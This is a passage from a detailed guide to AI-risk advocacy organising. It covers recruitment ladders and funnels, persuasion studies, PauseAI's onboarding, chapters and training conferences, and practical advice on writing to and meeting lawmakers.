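| An hour | Watch a recommended video or join an online welcome meeting | Write to or call a representative | Hand out leaflets, or talk to a friend who is starting to worry and suggest an action |
| Five hours | Come to a film screening and stay for the discussion | Join a protest | Visit a representative with other constituents |
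| Five days a week | No request yet | Try a role of two to five hours a week first | Work on strategy or lead a campaign, after a shorter trial |

An organiser can usually work out what to ask of someone by finding out how they feel about AI and how much time they have each week. Wiblin advises readers to choose one action and start this week, and this is also a good suggestion for an organiser to end the conversation with. After that, it is better to increase either the person's time commitment or their level of concern, but not both at once. A worried person who has written a letter could be asked for more hours, or could become more convinced by talking to someone knowledgeable, but asking them to quit their job would be premature.

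The actions in the five-minute row are the easiest to get from volunteers and probably the least valuable. Wiblin wants ordinary people to post their views repeatedly, partly to counter the fake accounts he sees arguing against regulation. But once a platform is full of fake accounts, journalists have less reason to believe any post, including the honest ones, while a letter with a local address is harder to mistake for the work of a bot.

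Some people skip most of the ladder. Ishual (2026), in *You (yes You) might secretly be really good at xrisk advocacy!*, describes moving from a senior job as a safety scientist in Yoshua Bengio's group to leading ControlAI's work in Canada. For someone with that background, a year spent on petitions would have been a waste. Organisers should therefore treat the ladder as a default and ask new people early whether they want to do more.

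### Firebell: spreading the message as the main action

Katja Grace's proposed group, Firebell, would make spreading the message its main action, whereas most campaigns spread the message so that somebody will later call a lawmaker or join a march. Once members had endorsed Firebell's statement that AI is an emergency, their job would be to "make noise" and recruit others. In the November memo, Grace imagines guides that members could add to and vote on. Some would be for ordinary conversations, such as those with family at Thanksgiving. Others would involve real bells, which members might ring across a city at eight every evening, or outside an AI company when it takes a more dangerous step. There might also be leaderboards for those who recruit the most.

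Firebell takes its name from a claim by the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, described in Grace (2021), that a fire alarm mainly lets everyone know it is now socially acceptable to act as if there were a fire. Without an alarm, people in a smoky room may be too embarrassed to react. Yudkowsky worried that no event in AI would ever give people the same signal, and Firebell is an attempt to have people give it themselves. A neighbour who hears twenty bells at eight o'clock learns that twenty households are worried about AI and don't mind others knowing, even though the bells don't explain why.

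Whether this could work depends heavily on how many people each member recruits. Suppose Firebell starts with 100 members. If every member, including newcomers, recruits one person each month, the group will have about 400,000 members after a year. If each member recruits an average of only half a person in total, the first 100 bring in 50, who bring in 25, and the group stops growing at about 200. Leaderboards might raise the average, but they would also reward members for signing up friends who don't intend to take any action.

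Grace expects the simple statement to keep the message from drifting as it spreads, which is an advantage for a group whose members choose their own methods. The statement doesn't include a policy, though, so members who agree only that there is an emergency may disagree about what to ask for when a bill comes up for a vote. "Telling politicians" is one way of making noise, but a politician who hears that there is an emergency will want to know what to do about it.

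Some people in AI safety doubt that the public should be involved at all. In *Live disagreements with people around me*, Grace (2026) disagrees with colleagues who think of the public as a "wild and crazy god" that might do anything once awake. Grace thinks it is far more important to stop dangerous AI soon than to avoid stopping too much of it, and on that view a clumsy public reaction is worth accepting. A reader who thinks bad regulation could itself do serious harm would find Firebell riskier.

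### What is known about changing people's minds

The Harvard talk is the closest thing to a test of an ordinary recruiting event. The speaker, Nate Soares, is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that warns of extinction from AI, and wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with Yudkowsky. In March 2026 he spoke for about 13 minutes, answered questions and objections from Greg Kestin of Harvard's physics department for 35, then took questions from the audience. About 180 people attended. They were polled anonymously before and after the event, choosing one of seven ranges for the probability that AI will cause human extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment if companies carry on largely unimpeded.

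Kestin and Soares found that the median estimate among the 89 people who answered both times rose from 50% to 70%. The median makes the change look bigger than it was, because the two figures are the midpoints of neighbouring ranges and 20 percentage points was the smallest rise it could show. The mean rose only from 50.5% to 56.9%. Fifty-four people gave the same answer twice, 29 moved up and six moved down.

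Newcomers moved most:

| Knew about the arguments beforehand | People | Moved up | Moved down | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

The fall among experts comes from two people, so it means very little. The pattern in the other rows is clearer and makes sense, since people who have heard an argument many times have usually decided what they think of it.

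Still, these people chose to attend a talk about a book with an alarming title. Their median answer beforehand was 50%, compared with 5% among AI researchers who answered a similar question in 2023. There was no control group, such as an audience at a different talk, so nobody can tell how much of the change came from the arguments and how much from answering the same question twice or wanting to please the speaker, who was still in the room and had co-written the study. The audience rated their earlier knowledge only after the talk, which may have changed how much they thought they had known. They also answered the second survey immediately after the talk, so the effect might have faded within days.

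An experiment by Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, avoids some of these problems because its participants were Americans who had signed up for a paid study of views on AI, not to hear about extinction. As a side test, 97 of them read a "Doomsday" packet of excerpts from three published articles on catastrophic risks and other serious harms from AI. Afterwards they rated AI's effect on society less positively and had less confidence in safety testing.

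The evidence for the first change is very strong. Hou and colleagues report a Bayes factor of about 147,000, meaning the answers were that many times more likely if views had changed than if they had not. This measures how sure one can be that there was a change, not how large it was. The evidence on safety testing is weaker. The Bayes factor was about 37, and the questions on testing were different before and after the reading. Everyone got them in the same order, so some of the drop may have come from the questions.

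The result on whether humans might lose control of AI was inconclusive, which is a problem for campaigners because loss of control is their central worry. Readers seem to have become more negative about AI in general, which is easier to achieve than convincing them of a particular danger. The before-and-after comparison had no control group. Participants were also paid to read closely and had to pass a comprehension test, unlike people who are handed a leaflet on their way to a train.

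In the main part of the same experiment, Hou and colleagues gave more than 700 other people neutral articles about AI, in versions that either did or didn't describe the systems as if they were human, for example by saying that they "think". The wording made little or no immediate difference to readers' views. A group debating whether its leaflet may say that an AI "wants" something could probably spend the time better on the leaflet's argument.

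Campaigners also run their own tests. AIGSI × AISGF, which raises money to explain AI risk to the public, uses targeted advertising and a chatbot to find out which explanations work. It claims that its side wins when both sides present their arguments. The Harvard evening mildly supports this claim for newcomers, though Kestin was there to raise objections and was not a committed opponent. A harder test would be a debate before the same audience against someone who thinks the risk is far-fetched and wants to win.

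None of these surveys measured whether anyone acted afterwards. A person can move from 50% to 70% and still never think about AI again. For recruitment, it would be more useful to know how many of the 180 people at Harvard would have stayed to write a letter.

### A recruitment funnel in numbers

Organisers call the path from first contact to active volunteer a funnel, because people drop out at each stage. The figures below are illustrative, for use until a group has its own counts. In one example, two volunteers run a stall for three hours and talk to 60 people. In another, an organiser asks ten friends.

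| Stage | Stall | Friends |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 60 | 10 |
| Give contact details or ask to hear more | 12 | 6 |
| Come to a welcome meeting | 4 | 3 |
| Complete a first task | 2 | 2 |
| Still active after three months | 1 | 1 |

In this example, the stall takes six hours of volunteers' time for each member who stays. Asking friends is much quicker, but the organiser can do it only once.

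If the group wants two new members from the stall instead of one, it could run a second stall, which would take another six hours, or phone the 12 people who left their details, which would take an hour at five minutes each. If the calls brought eight people to the meeting instead of four, and they stayed at the same rate, the group would get its second member in a sixth of the time. People who need a phone call may be a little less committed, which would reduce the gain, but the second stall would be the better choice only if the gain were much smaller.

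The funnel also shows why PauseAI advises groups to recruit continuously instead of only at the start. If a team of ten loses two people every three months, it needs 120 conversations at stalls each quarter to replace them. At that rate, a group that stops recruiting once it has ten members will be down to six in half a year.

### How recruitment goes wrong

Organisers who think time is short may be tempted to ask for too much too soon. Gates, for instance, believes that the chance to slow AI down probably won't last long and that too few people are acting on it. An organiser who shares this view may offer a role to anyone who looks interested. But the volunteer roles that PauseAI advertises require two to five hours a week for three months, or 26 to 65 hours in total. That is reasonable for someone who has helped at a few events but a lot for someone who came to see a film. Asking for too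 little is also a mistake, because an alarmed person with free time who is given only posts to share may conclude that the group isn't serious.

Many groups lose people by collecting names and then giving them nothing to do. PauseAI tries to prevent this with an early one-to-one meeting, from which each volunteer should leave with a role and a next step. A half-hour call with each of PauseAI's 200 or so monthly applicants would take 100 hours a month. If each caller gave two to five hours a week, this would occupy between five and twelve people who did no other work for the group. PauseAI's fortnightly group welcome calls are a sensible way to save time, although it is easier to leave a group call without having promised anything. A small local group can ring a dozen people individually in an evening, so it doesn't need group calls to save time.

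People also commonly feel helpless and frustrated when they first encounter the idea that AI could cause human extinction, according to *What we can do to prevent extinction by AI*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum. The Practivist Pod calls action "the best antidote for anxiety", and Craven likewise gave readers things to do along with the bad news. This is plausible, but the action has to follow from the fear. In November 2026 MIRI launched a video campaign that it planned to show in cinemas. In *rcc's Shortform*, rcc (2026) complained that the video makes viewers sad about extinction and then asks them to oppose superintelligence, without explaining what superintelligence is or why it would kill anyone. Another commenter replied that plenty of people already distrust AI companies and know the idea. That may be true of many viewers, but a volunteer at a stall can ask what someone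 already knows and explain the rest.

Some people will think the fear is a trick. In *I don't believe AI will kill us all*, a response to Jacob Coxon's public resignation from Anthropic, Tenbarge (2026) describes a billionaire campaign to profit from panic. Tenbarge adds that Coxon had reportedly worked there for about six weeks, or a few months at most. Coxon's warning could still be true, but a recruiter who cites it without mentioning how briefly Coxon worked there may lose a listener who looks it up later.

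PauseAI's guide offers the least help with burnout. For volunteers who lose interest, it recommends social events, more say in decisions and tasks that people enjoy. These are good remedies for boredom, but they do less for someone like Laiba Rehman, the volunteer who put a degree on hold and told Huck that she cries about AI a few times a week. Rehman has leafleted, given public talks, run media campaigns and helped to organise an emergency protest. Alarmed people like her are the most useful recruits a group can find, so an organiser with a long list of jobs will keep giving them more work.

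An organiser can agree a limit on hours with each volunteer at the start and keep to it even if the volunteer offers to do more. It also helps to have two people who can do each important job, so that either can take a month off and the group can survive if one leaves. Some of PauseAI's early groups could not survive such a loss.

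## Training members and running local groups

Most people who agree to help have never campaigned before, and they will probably do very little until somebody gives them work and shows them how to do it. PauseAI is the easiest organisation in the field to study because it publishes detailed procedures for this, although local practice may be quite different.

### From sign-up to a first task

New volunteers sign up on PauseAI's website or its Discord server. In the process PauseAI originally described, an automatic message alerted the onboarding team, and one of its members invited the newcomer to a one-to-one call. The caller asked the newcomer to help an existing local group, start a new one, or join a team that does a particular job for the international organisation. PauseAI now also invites newcomers to a welcome meeting or a local social event, and its onboarding volunteers may offer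 individual calls, which are no longer a standard step.

PauseAI recommends that local organisers have a conversation with each new volunteer. The organiser asks why the person joined, explains the group's goals, finds out what work appeals to them and proposes a role. A retired teacher who enjoys writing, for example, might agree to handle letters to local newspapers and send the first one by Friday. If someone is still unsure what to do, PauseAI suggests a second conversation to agree a specific plan. It also suggests a quick text between meetings to ask how the work is going.

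Experienced campaigners can easily forget how hard a first task is. A co-founder of PauseAI Australia describes the difficulty in a comment on *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement* (da Rui and Fournes, 2026), a post by two of PauseAI's leaders. He or she spent about six hours on a first email to a politician, then went into a first meeting with very little to draw on and came out demoralised. The chapter now gives newcomers sample emails and compares the replies they get. An experienced volunteer can also come along to a newcomer's first meeting or talk it over afterwards, which takes only an hour or two of the volunteer's time.

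### Roles, meetings and decisions

PauseAI's example of a local team has four roles. A media outreach coordinator writes to newspapers, keeps in touch with local journalists and sends out press releases before big events. A coalition builder speaks at other groups' meetings and invites their members to events. A congressional outreach specialist plans letter-writing and phone campaigns and books meetings with lawmakers' offices. An events planner runs protests and public talks. None of these roles includes looking after new members, so that job will probably fall to the organiser. PauseAI's template also has a column for each person's weekly hours, which is useful because a group in which one person gives fifteen hours and everyone else gives one is in trouble even if every role is filled.

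PauseAI recommends meetings of about an hour, held anywhere from weekly to monthly. In its sample agenda, volunteers first report what they have been doing. The group then discusses priorities, plans events and collects new ideas, and each volunteer finishes by saying what they will do before the next meeting. If ten people each spoke for two minutes in each round, the opening and closing rounds would take 40 minutes, leaving 20 for everything else. A group of that size could share updates in writing beforehand and keep the closing round, since that is when volunteers commit to tasks.

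The guide lets each group choose how it makes decisions. Members should know in advance whether a decision needs unanimity, a majority or only the facilitator's judgement, and this can depend on how important the decision is. A group might let the events planner choose a venue, vote on which campaign to join, and require everyone's agreement before it endorses another organisation's protest. The facilitator keeps the discussion to one item at a time and makes sure somebody records the decisions. If two people do all the talking, the facilitator can ask everyone to speak in turn or split the room into pairs for a few minutes.

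### The federation charter

PauseAI's local groups belong to a federation whose members share a mission, values and message but have "significant local autonomy" in everything else, according to a charter dated 26 March 2026 (PauseAI Global, 2026). The charter defines three tiers, which differ in maturity, accountability and the support they receive. For most volunteers, the relevant step is from local group, the first tier, to chapter, the second. The table below combines the charter with what PauseAI asks of national chapters.

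| | Local group | National chapter |
|---|---|---|
| What it is | An informal group in a town, region or country | A formal body with named leaders and a signed agreement |
| How it begins | The country's chapter lead or PauseAI's organising director approves it | It shows that it can run sustained campaigns and keep a core team together |
| What it owes | Permission before using PauseAI's resources; regional media requests go to the national team | Monthly targets, notes from leadership meetings, a national strategy |
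| What it receives | Resources and a listing on the website | Coaching, small grants, official email addresses and the details of people who sign up in its country |

A chapter may also register as a legal entity, which is optional.

PauseAI sets demanding targets for its chapters. Each month, a chapter should hold a leadership meeting, a social event and a campaign action, and collect at least 20 signatures for PauseAI's statement. A chapter with up to 20 active members should also bring in five new sign-ups a month, and one with more than 50 should bring in 20. Chapters should also publish three or four social media posts a week and hold a public protest every quarter. PauseAI accepts that not every chapter will meet every target. If a chapter falls short for three months without explaining why, the organising director gets in touch, and the chapter may get help to rebuild or go back to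 being an informal community.

This process is fairly lenient, and a struggling chapter can keep its status by answering an email. But the targets measure only activity and growth, so two exhausted people could meet nearly all of them while the other members did nothing.

PauseAI's paid executive team sets the themes of international campaigns after consulting chapter leaders, who adapt the themes to their own countries. An advisory council of experienced volunteers can argue against a decision, but its members agree to respect the executive team's final decision.

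The rules on who may speak for PauseAI are less clear. Da Rui and Fournes explain that important or national press requests go to the international communications director, but PauseAI's requirements for chapters make each chapter's own communications lead the main contact for the national press. Volunteers need to know which rule applies when a national newspaper calls. Germany has a clearer arrangement for politicians, who have one lobbyist to contact.

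PauseAI Global licenses its name to chapters and can revoke the licence. In mid-2026 it was also arranging to control the web domains and social media channels that chapters rely on.

### Local freedom and a consistent message

Da Rui and Fournes compare the federation to an octopus, which has most of its neurons in its arms, so each arm can sense and act without waiting for the brain. The comparison explains the licence less well than it explains why local freedom is appealing.

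Some central control helps local groups present a consistent demand. A founding director of PauseAI Australia estimates that about half of the people who join are much less interested in extinction than in other risks or grievances about AI. If every group campaigned on what its members cared about most, a lawmaker could hear about data centres from one PauseAI group and extinction from the next, and might reasonably conclude that PauseAI had no particular demand. The Australian chapter lets people join for their own reasons but keeps its message focused on extinction when speaking to politicians and journalists.

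Shared documents can't guarantee that speakers give a consistent message. One person who attended the London march in February 2026 complained that PauseAI's speaker did not mention extinction, although the group's written positions do. A ten-minute rehearsal would probably have improved consistency more than another written policy.

Chapters that talk to each other can also catch mistakes that a head office might miss. An Australian volunteer proposed guidelines for ethical investors that would consider how much a company contributes to catastrophic risk. When a director of the chapter raised the idea at a meeting of national representatives, someone from another country with climate campaigning experience warned within minutes that the industry could turn it into a sham, and gave examples from greenwashing. Local independence also helps in a crisis. When PauseAI Global was short of money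 in 2026, the Australians could say that their volunteers would carry on even if the international structure paused.

It therefore makes sense for PauseAI to be strict about its central demand and relaxed about how groups campaign for it. Control of the accounts is harder to justify on these grounds. It would let PauseAI Global stop a rogue chapter quickly, but also take away an audience that volunteers had spent years building. Before signing, a chapter should ask who would make that decision and how it could appeal.

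### Training conferences, internships and courses

PauseAI's main training event is a conference called PauseCon, first held in London in June 2025. PauseAI UK's *PauseCon London 2025* advertised training in community building, social media strategy and digital organising, as well as guest speakers and a closing protest. Some participants had already met policymakers and run a small organisation for half a year, while others still felt awkward talking about AI risk with their families.

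| PauseCon | Length | Main contents | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| London, June 2025 | – | Organising and social media workshops, AI governance, leafleting, a protest | About 60 volunteers |
| Brussels, February 2026 | Two days of workshops, then a public conference | Training for organisers; conference at the European Parliament | – |
| Washington, April 2026 | Four days | Lobbying workshop, meetings with congressional offices, a protest | At least 60 with meetings |
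| London, September 2026 | Two days of workshops, then a morning panel | Running local groups, explaining catastrophic risk, planning campaigns, canvassing | 107 listed as attending |

The attendance figures are rough. The event page for the first PauseCon lists 96 people as attending, but the organisers counted about 60 volunteers, perhaps because some people came for only part of it or never turned up. For the September event, PauseAI's *PauseCon London 2026* lists free participation, with three nights' accommodation for up to 70 people, so some of the 107 presumably lived nearby or found their own place to stay.

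PauseAI US ran the Washington conference separately and built it around grassroots lobbying. *Reflections on PauseCon 2026*, an account by a participant who works at MIRI, describes volunteers from as far away as Idaho and Alaska practising polite, professional conversations with policymakers before visiting congressional offices. An organising director had booked the meetings in advance. That was sensible for a four-day event, but the participant regretted getting little practice at arranging meetings, which seemed one of the hardest steps. Volunteers will have to arrange their own meetings when they get home.

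PauseAI US also trains people through longer commitments. It asks its local leaders for five to ten hours a week. According to *Local Group Leader*, a volunteer advertisement, leaders recruit members, run lobbying campaigns, gather petition signatures and get to know local activists and journalists. The summer internship has similar duties, with more structure and regular workshops on particular skills. It may suit beginners better, because the advertisement asks leaders for strong organising experience.

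PauseAI US hoped to grow from about 30 local groups to about 75 during 2026. Even with only one leader per new group, it would need about 45 more leaders, each giving 5 to 10 hours a week. A single conference for a few dozen people, many of whom already lead groups, would be unlikely to supply that many.

Torchbearer Community trains people to meet legislators through a programme called Democracy in Practice. *Cheat sheet*, a page of tips for volunteers, describes it as citizen-driven training and resources for meetings about existential risk from AI. The programme may still be at an early stage, because Torchbearer Community's *Our impact* lists structured training for new advocates among the things the group is still building. The group says its members have contacted hundreds of lawmakers and held dozens of meetings in person, but some of them may have learned by doing this rather than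 from a course.

### Whether PauseCon can take the credit

PauseAI's *PauseCon London 26 applications now open* describes PauseCon's aim as preparing people to go home, build local groups and run campaigns. Some participants have done so. After the first conference, PauseAI Germany organised a petition that 150 German professors signed. Another participant, Didier Coeurnelle, initiated and funded the next PauseCon in Brussels. A software developer who attended the Brussels conference in February 2026 then left his job and has volunteered full time since March.

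It is much harder to say what these people would have done without the training. PauseAI Germany was already active before the London conference and had other help. Torchbearer Community counts PauseAI Germany's establishment as a legal entity among its own achievements. PauseCon's organisers also look for people willing to commit their time, and such people are more likely than most to start something afterwards.

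The developer's story is a little more informative. He had been following podcasts about AI for months when he found a recording of a talk from the first PauseCon, which he says made him decide to act. In Brussels, for the first time, he met people in person who shared his concern, and he says this pretty much convinced him that he could make a difference. So the conference may have helped him most by ending his isolation, which was not the workshops' main purpose. But he is one enthusiast who chose to write about his experience, and people who went home and did nothing have less reason to post about it.

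PauseAI could find out more with few resources. Its September conference had a waiting list. If the organisers drew lots for the last 30 places among equally suitable applicants, they could ask the winners and 30 of the losers six months later whether they had led an event or started a group. A test that small would reliably detect only a large difference, such as a rise from 10% to 40%, but PauseAI could repeat it at each conference and combine the results.

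### Research on what develops activists

The most relevant research that organisers cite is *How Organizations Develop Activists* (2014) by the political scientist Hahrie Han. It uses observation, surveys and field experiments to compare local chapters of national health and environmental associations with strong and weak records of getting people involved. In some chapters, a few "lone wolves" did nearly everything themselves. Others were good at mobilising people. The most active chapters both mobilised people and organised them. Their leaders gave members work that they had to do together, let them make real decisions about it and coached them.

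Chapters with keener members have more people to coach, so Han's comparison cannot show on its own that coaching made the chapters active. Han's article *The Organizational Roots of Political Activism* (2016) addresses part of this problem with three field experiments that randomly varied how an organisation approached people. Those approached in a way meant to build a relationship were more likely to sign a petition, recruit others or attend a meeting. These are early steps on the ladder of engagement, so even a large effect on them would not show that the same approach produces people who can lead a group for a year.

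Da Rui and Fournes use Han's book to argue that PauseAI should develop its members' abilities and have organisers train other organisers. They also cite Doug McAdam's study of Freedom Summer, a high-risk civil rights campaign in Mississippi in 1964. Everyone who applied believed in the cause. Those who took part differed from those who withdrew mainly in knowing other participants and having organised before, not in how strongly they believed. Volunteering for an evening at the library is far less dangerous, so friends may matter less there. Even so, the members most frightened of AI won't necessarily be the most reliable.

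Han's results probably apply to AI groups, at least in direction. An organiser can easily get to know volunteers before asking them for something, even over a video call. The advice about teams is harder to follow because Han studied established associations, whereas a new AI group may have six members in one city and a chat channel. In a group that size, one person may do most of the work because there is hardly anyone else.

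Online work can also keep people apart. PauseAI UK has built a platform where volunteers can join or run projects, claim defined tasks and record their progress. This divides up work efficiently and gives people a chance to run something, but two volunteers who each claim a task may never speak. If Han is right about the value of working together, an organiser should set aside some tasks for pairs, such as preparing a talk that both will give.

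### Common failures

Some PauseAI groups have ended because they depended on one leader. PauseAI advises new organisers to find a partner from the start. In Germany, a full-time volunteer travels to help each new local group with its first event, and the national chapter promises to keep the group stable if its leader has to leave. PauseAI's rules for national chapters offer less protection. A chapter needs people to cover overall leadership, communications and organising, but one person may do more than one of these jobs, so a chapter could fill every role and still depend on a single volunteer. A better test is to ask who would run next month's meeting if the leader fell ill.

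Professionals as well as beginners can hold meetings that produce talk but no decisions. A leadership team of around twenty people used to set PauseAI's direction, with different members attending each meeting, but a small executive team has replaced it. PauseAI now records who made each significant decision, when and why, under the rule that "if it's not written down, it doesn't exist." A local group needs only a shared document with a name and a date beside each task. If members keep leaving meetings without anything to do, PauseAI suggests giving more of the agenda to the final round of commitments.

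Volunteers will leave even well-run groups. A local group could give its roles three-month terms, as PauseAI does for its volunteers, so that it knows when to ask whether someone wants to continue. A person who is leaving could spend their last two weeks working alongside a replacement. The group should never keep its passwords or contact list in one member's private account.

Conduct problems are the most difficult of these failures, because the person responsible may be a leader or a friend. PauseAI's *Code of Conduct* applies to all its events and online spaces, and directs complaints to a designated safeguarding contact. Its *Safeguarding Protocol* covers everyone who takes part, including people under 18. Under its *Sexual Harassment Policy*, PauseAI promises to follow up within three working days and forbids retaliation against anyone who raises a concern in good faith. A contact outside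 the group is especially useful when the complaint is about the local organiser. Volunteers may not know that the contact exists, so organisers should tell newcomers about it at the welcome meeting. In a far more serious case, StopAI had to warn the authorities and AI companies about a senior member who had allegedly assaulted a colleague, according to Transformer's *A brief guide to the groups protesting over AI*.

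PauseAI had no such authority in its most public conduct dispute. For months, people working on AI safety had complained about personal attacks on social media by Holly Elmore, who leads PauseAI US. One person she had criticised said he had asked both organisations several times to take a stand, without success. Later in 2026, PauseAI publicly withdrew its endorsement of PauseAI US's current leadership, saying it condemned character attacks. Because PauseAI US was independent, PauseAI could distance itself from Elmore but could not remove her. In March, PauseAI had added to the confusion about the two organisations' relationship by listing the United States on its national groups web page as one of the few countries whose national group was not run by volunteers.

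*PauseAI has officially disendorsed PauseAI US*, an online discussion that followed, shows how hard it is to write a good rule about this. One commenter had been reluctant to join PauseAI UK because they thought it endorsed Elmore's approach. Others defended her, or argued that PauseAI's rule went too far because a campaign must be able to call a powerful person untrustworthy. A more workable suggestion was that organisations should stick to facts they can verify, such as a company's broken promise, and leave judgements of character to individuals. A local group could adopt that rule for its leaflets and social media accounts, though its members would still have to make clear when they were speaking only for themselves.

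## Writing to and meeting lawmakers

A volunteer can send a lawmaker a pre-written email in two minutes, while a meeting can take most of a day. Lawmakers' offices treat the two very differently, so a group with few volunteer hours should consider which to ask of its members.

### Five ways to make contact

Volunteers should normally contact the lawmakers who represent them. American offices look for an address in the district before they count a message, and British MPs by convention deal only with their own constituents. Members of the House of Lords have no constituents, so anyone can write to them, but no voter can remove them.

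| Contact | Preparation | Request | Follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Form email | Check the address and the lawmaker's name; rewrite at least the opening lines | One action, with the bill's number | Answer the stock reply with a question |
| Personal letter or email | Look up the lawmaker's committees and past remarks on AI; choose one reason of your own | The same, phrased as a question that needs an answer | Write again after a month, or when the bill moves |
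| Phone call | Write out two or three sentences; have your postcode ready | Ask the lawmaker to support the bill, and ask for their current position | Email the same request, especially after leaving a voicemail |
| Meeting with staff | Ask two to four weeks ahead, giving the topic, the date and who will come; prepare a summary of one or two pages | A decision that the aide can take to the lawmaker | Send thanks, the summary and any promised answers; agree when to check back |
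| Meeting with the lawmaker | As for staff; in Britain, ask for an appointment at the MP's constituency surgery | A public step that the lawmaker can take personally | Record what they promised, check that they did it, and ask for introductions to colleagues |

5 Calls offers a good model for phoning a representative. The caller gives their name, city and postcode, then asks the representative to cosponsor H.R. 9917, the AI Kill Switch Act. The bill would require AI companies to maintain the technical means to slow down or shut off their models, report serious safety incidents, and submit systems for testing before release. The call takes a minute or two. A junior member of staff usually answers and just notes the bill and the caller's position, so callers don't need to win an argument.

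A letter should give the writer's own reason for caring about the issue, which a script can't supply. A nurse, for example, might write: "I work nights at the county hospital, where a software failure this year left us treating patients from paper notes. I want to know that a company could switch off an AI system that caused something worse. Will you cosponsor H.R. 9917?" This is short enough for an aide to summarise in a line, and it ends with a question that the office has to answer or visibly avoid.

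### What happens inside the office

In a congressional office, an intern or junior aide reads the message, checks the address, and enters the subject and the sender's position in a database. The office then sends its standard reply on that subject. Most offices also compile a report on their mail, usually weekly, and many of these reports cover only the subjects with the most messages. Forty letters might get AI into the report if they arrive in one week, but probably not if they are spread over a year, so an organiser should pick a week for everyone to write, well before any vote.

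Besides tallying letters, staff often set aside unusual or moving ones for the lawmaker to read. They may do this even if nobody else has written about the subject that week.

Surveys of congressional staff by the Congressional Management Foundation, a non-profit that helps congressional offices run better, are encouraging for small groups. In about 70% of offices, staff said that fewer than 50 personal messages could be enough to make the office consider doing what the writers asked. In 2010, 97% of staff said that a visit from constituents would have some or a lot of influence on an undecided lawmaker. But these are staff opinions about influence, and staff who spend their days answering constituents have reason to believe that constituents matter. Their answers were also about undecided lawmakers, and fifty letters are much less likely to move a lawmaker who has already promised to vote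 the other way.

### Mass emails and letters written by AI

Templates may make up as much as 90% of the messages that legislators receive. Staff take the effort behind a message as a sign of how much the sender cares, and adding a name to a template takes almost no effort. Staff usually still count template messages, so sending one is better than sending nothing, but an organiser with twenty willing people should try hard to get each of them to write a letter in their own words.

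Message totals can make a mass campaign seem to involve more people than it does. Andrea (2026), writing for ControlAI, reported that more than 30,000 people had sent over 160,000 messages to British and American lawmakers by January 2026. That is about five messages each, partly because every American has a representative and two senators to write to. Even if all 30,000 people had been Americans spread evenly across the country, only about 70 in each House district would have written over the whole campaign. A local group can give a lawmaker a more honest and useful figure by counting how many different constituents wrote.

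AI has made it harder for lawmakers' offices to judge how much effort went into a letter. *The potential impact of emerging technologies on democratic representation* (2023), by the political scientists Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner, describes a 2020 experiment in which they sent about 32,000 emails to more than 7,000 American state legislators. People wrote some of the emails, and GPT-3, an early language model, wrote the rest. The reply rate for the AI-written emails was only about two percentage points lower. Language models have improved greatly since then, so an aide today has little chance of recognising an AI-written letter by reading it.

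It would be shortsighted for a campaign to let AI write its members' letters. Once staff know that anyone can generate five hundred different letters in a few minutes, they can no longer take variety as proof that five hundred people care, and they have good reason to discount all personal-looking mail, including letters people wrote themselves. Calls and visits are harder to fake and will probably become more valuable. Groups that warn about AI would also look foolish if a journalist caught them automating their supporters' letters. A volunteer can reasonably use a model to check spelling or find a bill number, but the reasons in the letter should be their own, if only because an aide may ring to ask about them.

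### Running a half-hour meeting

Volunteers who ask to see a lawmaker often meet an aide instead, which can be just as useful. The aide who covers technology may well write the note the lawmaker reads before a vote, and usually has more time for questions.

Torres (2026) used materials from ControlAI and PauseAI to make a one-page *Meeting Cheat Sheet* that helps volunteers plan a 30-minute meeting. The visitors spend two minutes on thanks and introductions, then five on who is worried about AI, with a list of signatories to the Center for AI Safety's statement on the table. They spend seven minutes explaining that developers train AI systems without fully understanding them, and eight on solutions. The last eight minutes are for questions and the visitors' request. Torres advises visitors to quote famous people for the alarming claims, to notice what the person they are meeting writes down,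 and to say "I don't know" when they don't know an answer.

The plan has two weaknesses. It leaves the request until the end, which visitors may not reach if the meeting starts late. They would do better to make the request in the first two minutes and repeat it before they leave. Torres also lists three requests: a briefing on AI risks, a prohibition on superintelligence through national security authorities, and an international treaty. An aide can arrange a briefing but can't deliver a treaty, so a first visit should probably focus on the briefing.

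Volunteers should also check the facts on the card. Torres suggests answering the objection that experts disagree by saying that they differ only over whether the risk is 10% or 50%, and that "even the floor is 10%." This is wrong, because the median estimate among AI researchers surveyed in 2023 was 5%, and some experts put the risk close to zero. An aide who knows this may stop trusting the rest of the presentation.

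The practical lessons on the card come from García Martínez's *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*. García Martínez, a policy adviser at ControlAI, gave the first 70 or so briefings to British politicians, although Torres describes them as congressional briefings. Most of the lessons should apply anywhere. Aides are candid, so they are good people to test a new argument on. Visitors should accept an offer of coffee, because they are trying to start a relationship, and should be slow to change their approach after one bad meeting. ControlAI was told early on that no politician would sign anything containing the word "extinction", which turned out to be false.

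After the meeting, the group should send its summary and any answers it promised within a day or so, while the aide still remembers who came. In one survey, 94% of congressional offices found a written summary helpful. A member should also schedule a date to ask what the lawmaker decided, since an office with dozens of other visitors is unlikely to volunteer it.

### Experiments on contact from constituents

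Three field experiments in American state legislatures come closest to testing whether contacting lawmakers changes their votes. In each, the researchers or campaigners approached legislators chosen at random, so those who were approached and those who were not should have been similar beforehand.

In *Does Grassroots Lobbying Work?* (2009), Daniel Bergan studied an email campaign for a smoke-free workplace bill in New Hampshire. Supporters of the bill emailed a random selection of legislators, who were about 20 percentage points more likely than the rest to vote as the campaign wanted, both on whether to keep the bill alive and on whether to pass it. Bergan and Richard Cole ran a similar test in Michigan for *Call Your Legislator* (2015), using phone calls from constituents about an anti-bullying bill. The calls raised the chance that a legislator would support the bill by about 12 percentage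 points.

For *Can Learning Constituency Opinion Affect How Legislators Vote?* (2011), Daniel Butler and David Nickerson surveyed 10,690 people in New Mexico about the governor's spending proposals for a special session in 2008. They then gave a random half of the legislators the results for their own districts. Those legislators were much more likely than the rest to vote in line with local opinion. This supports the idea behind writing to lawmakers, that they often don't know what their voters think and will adjust when they find out, though the experiment didn't test letters themselves.

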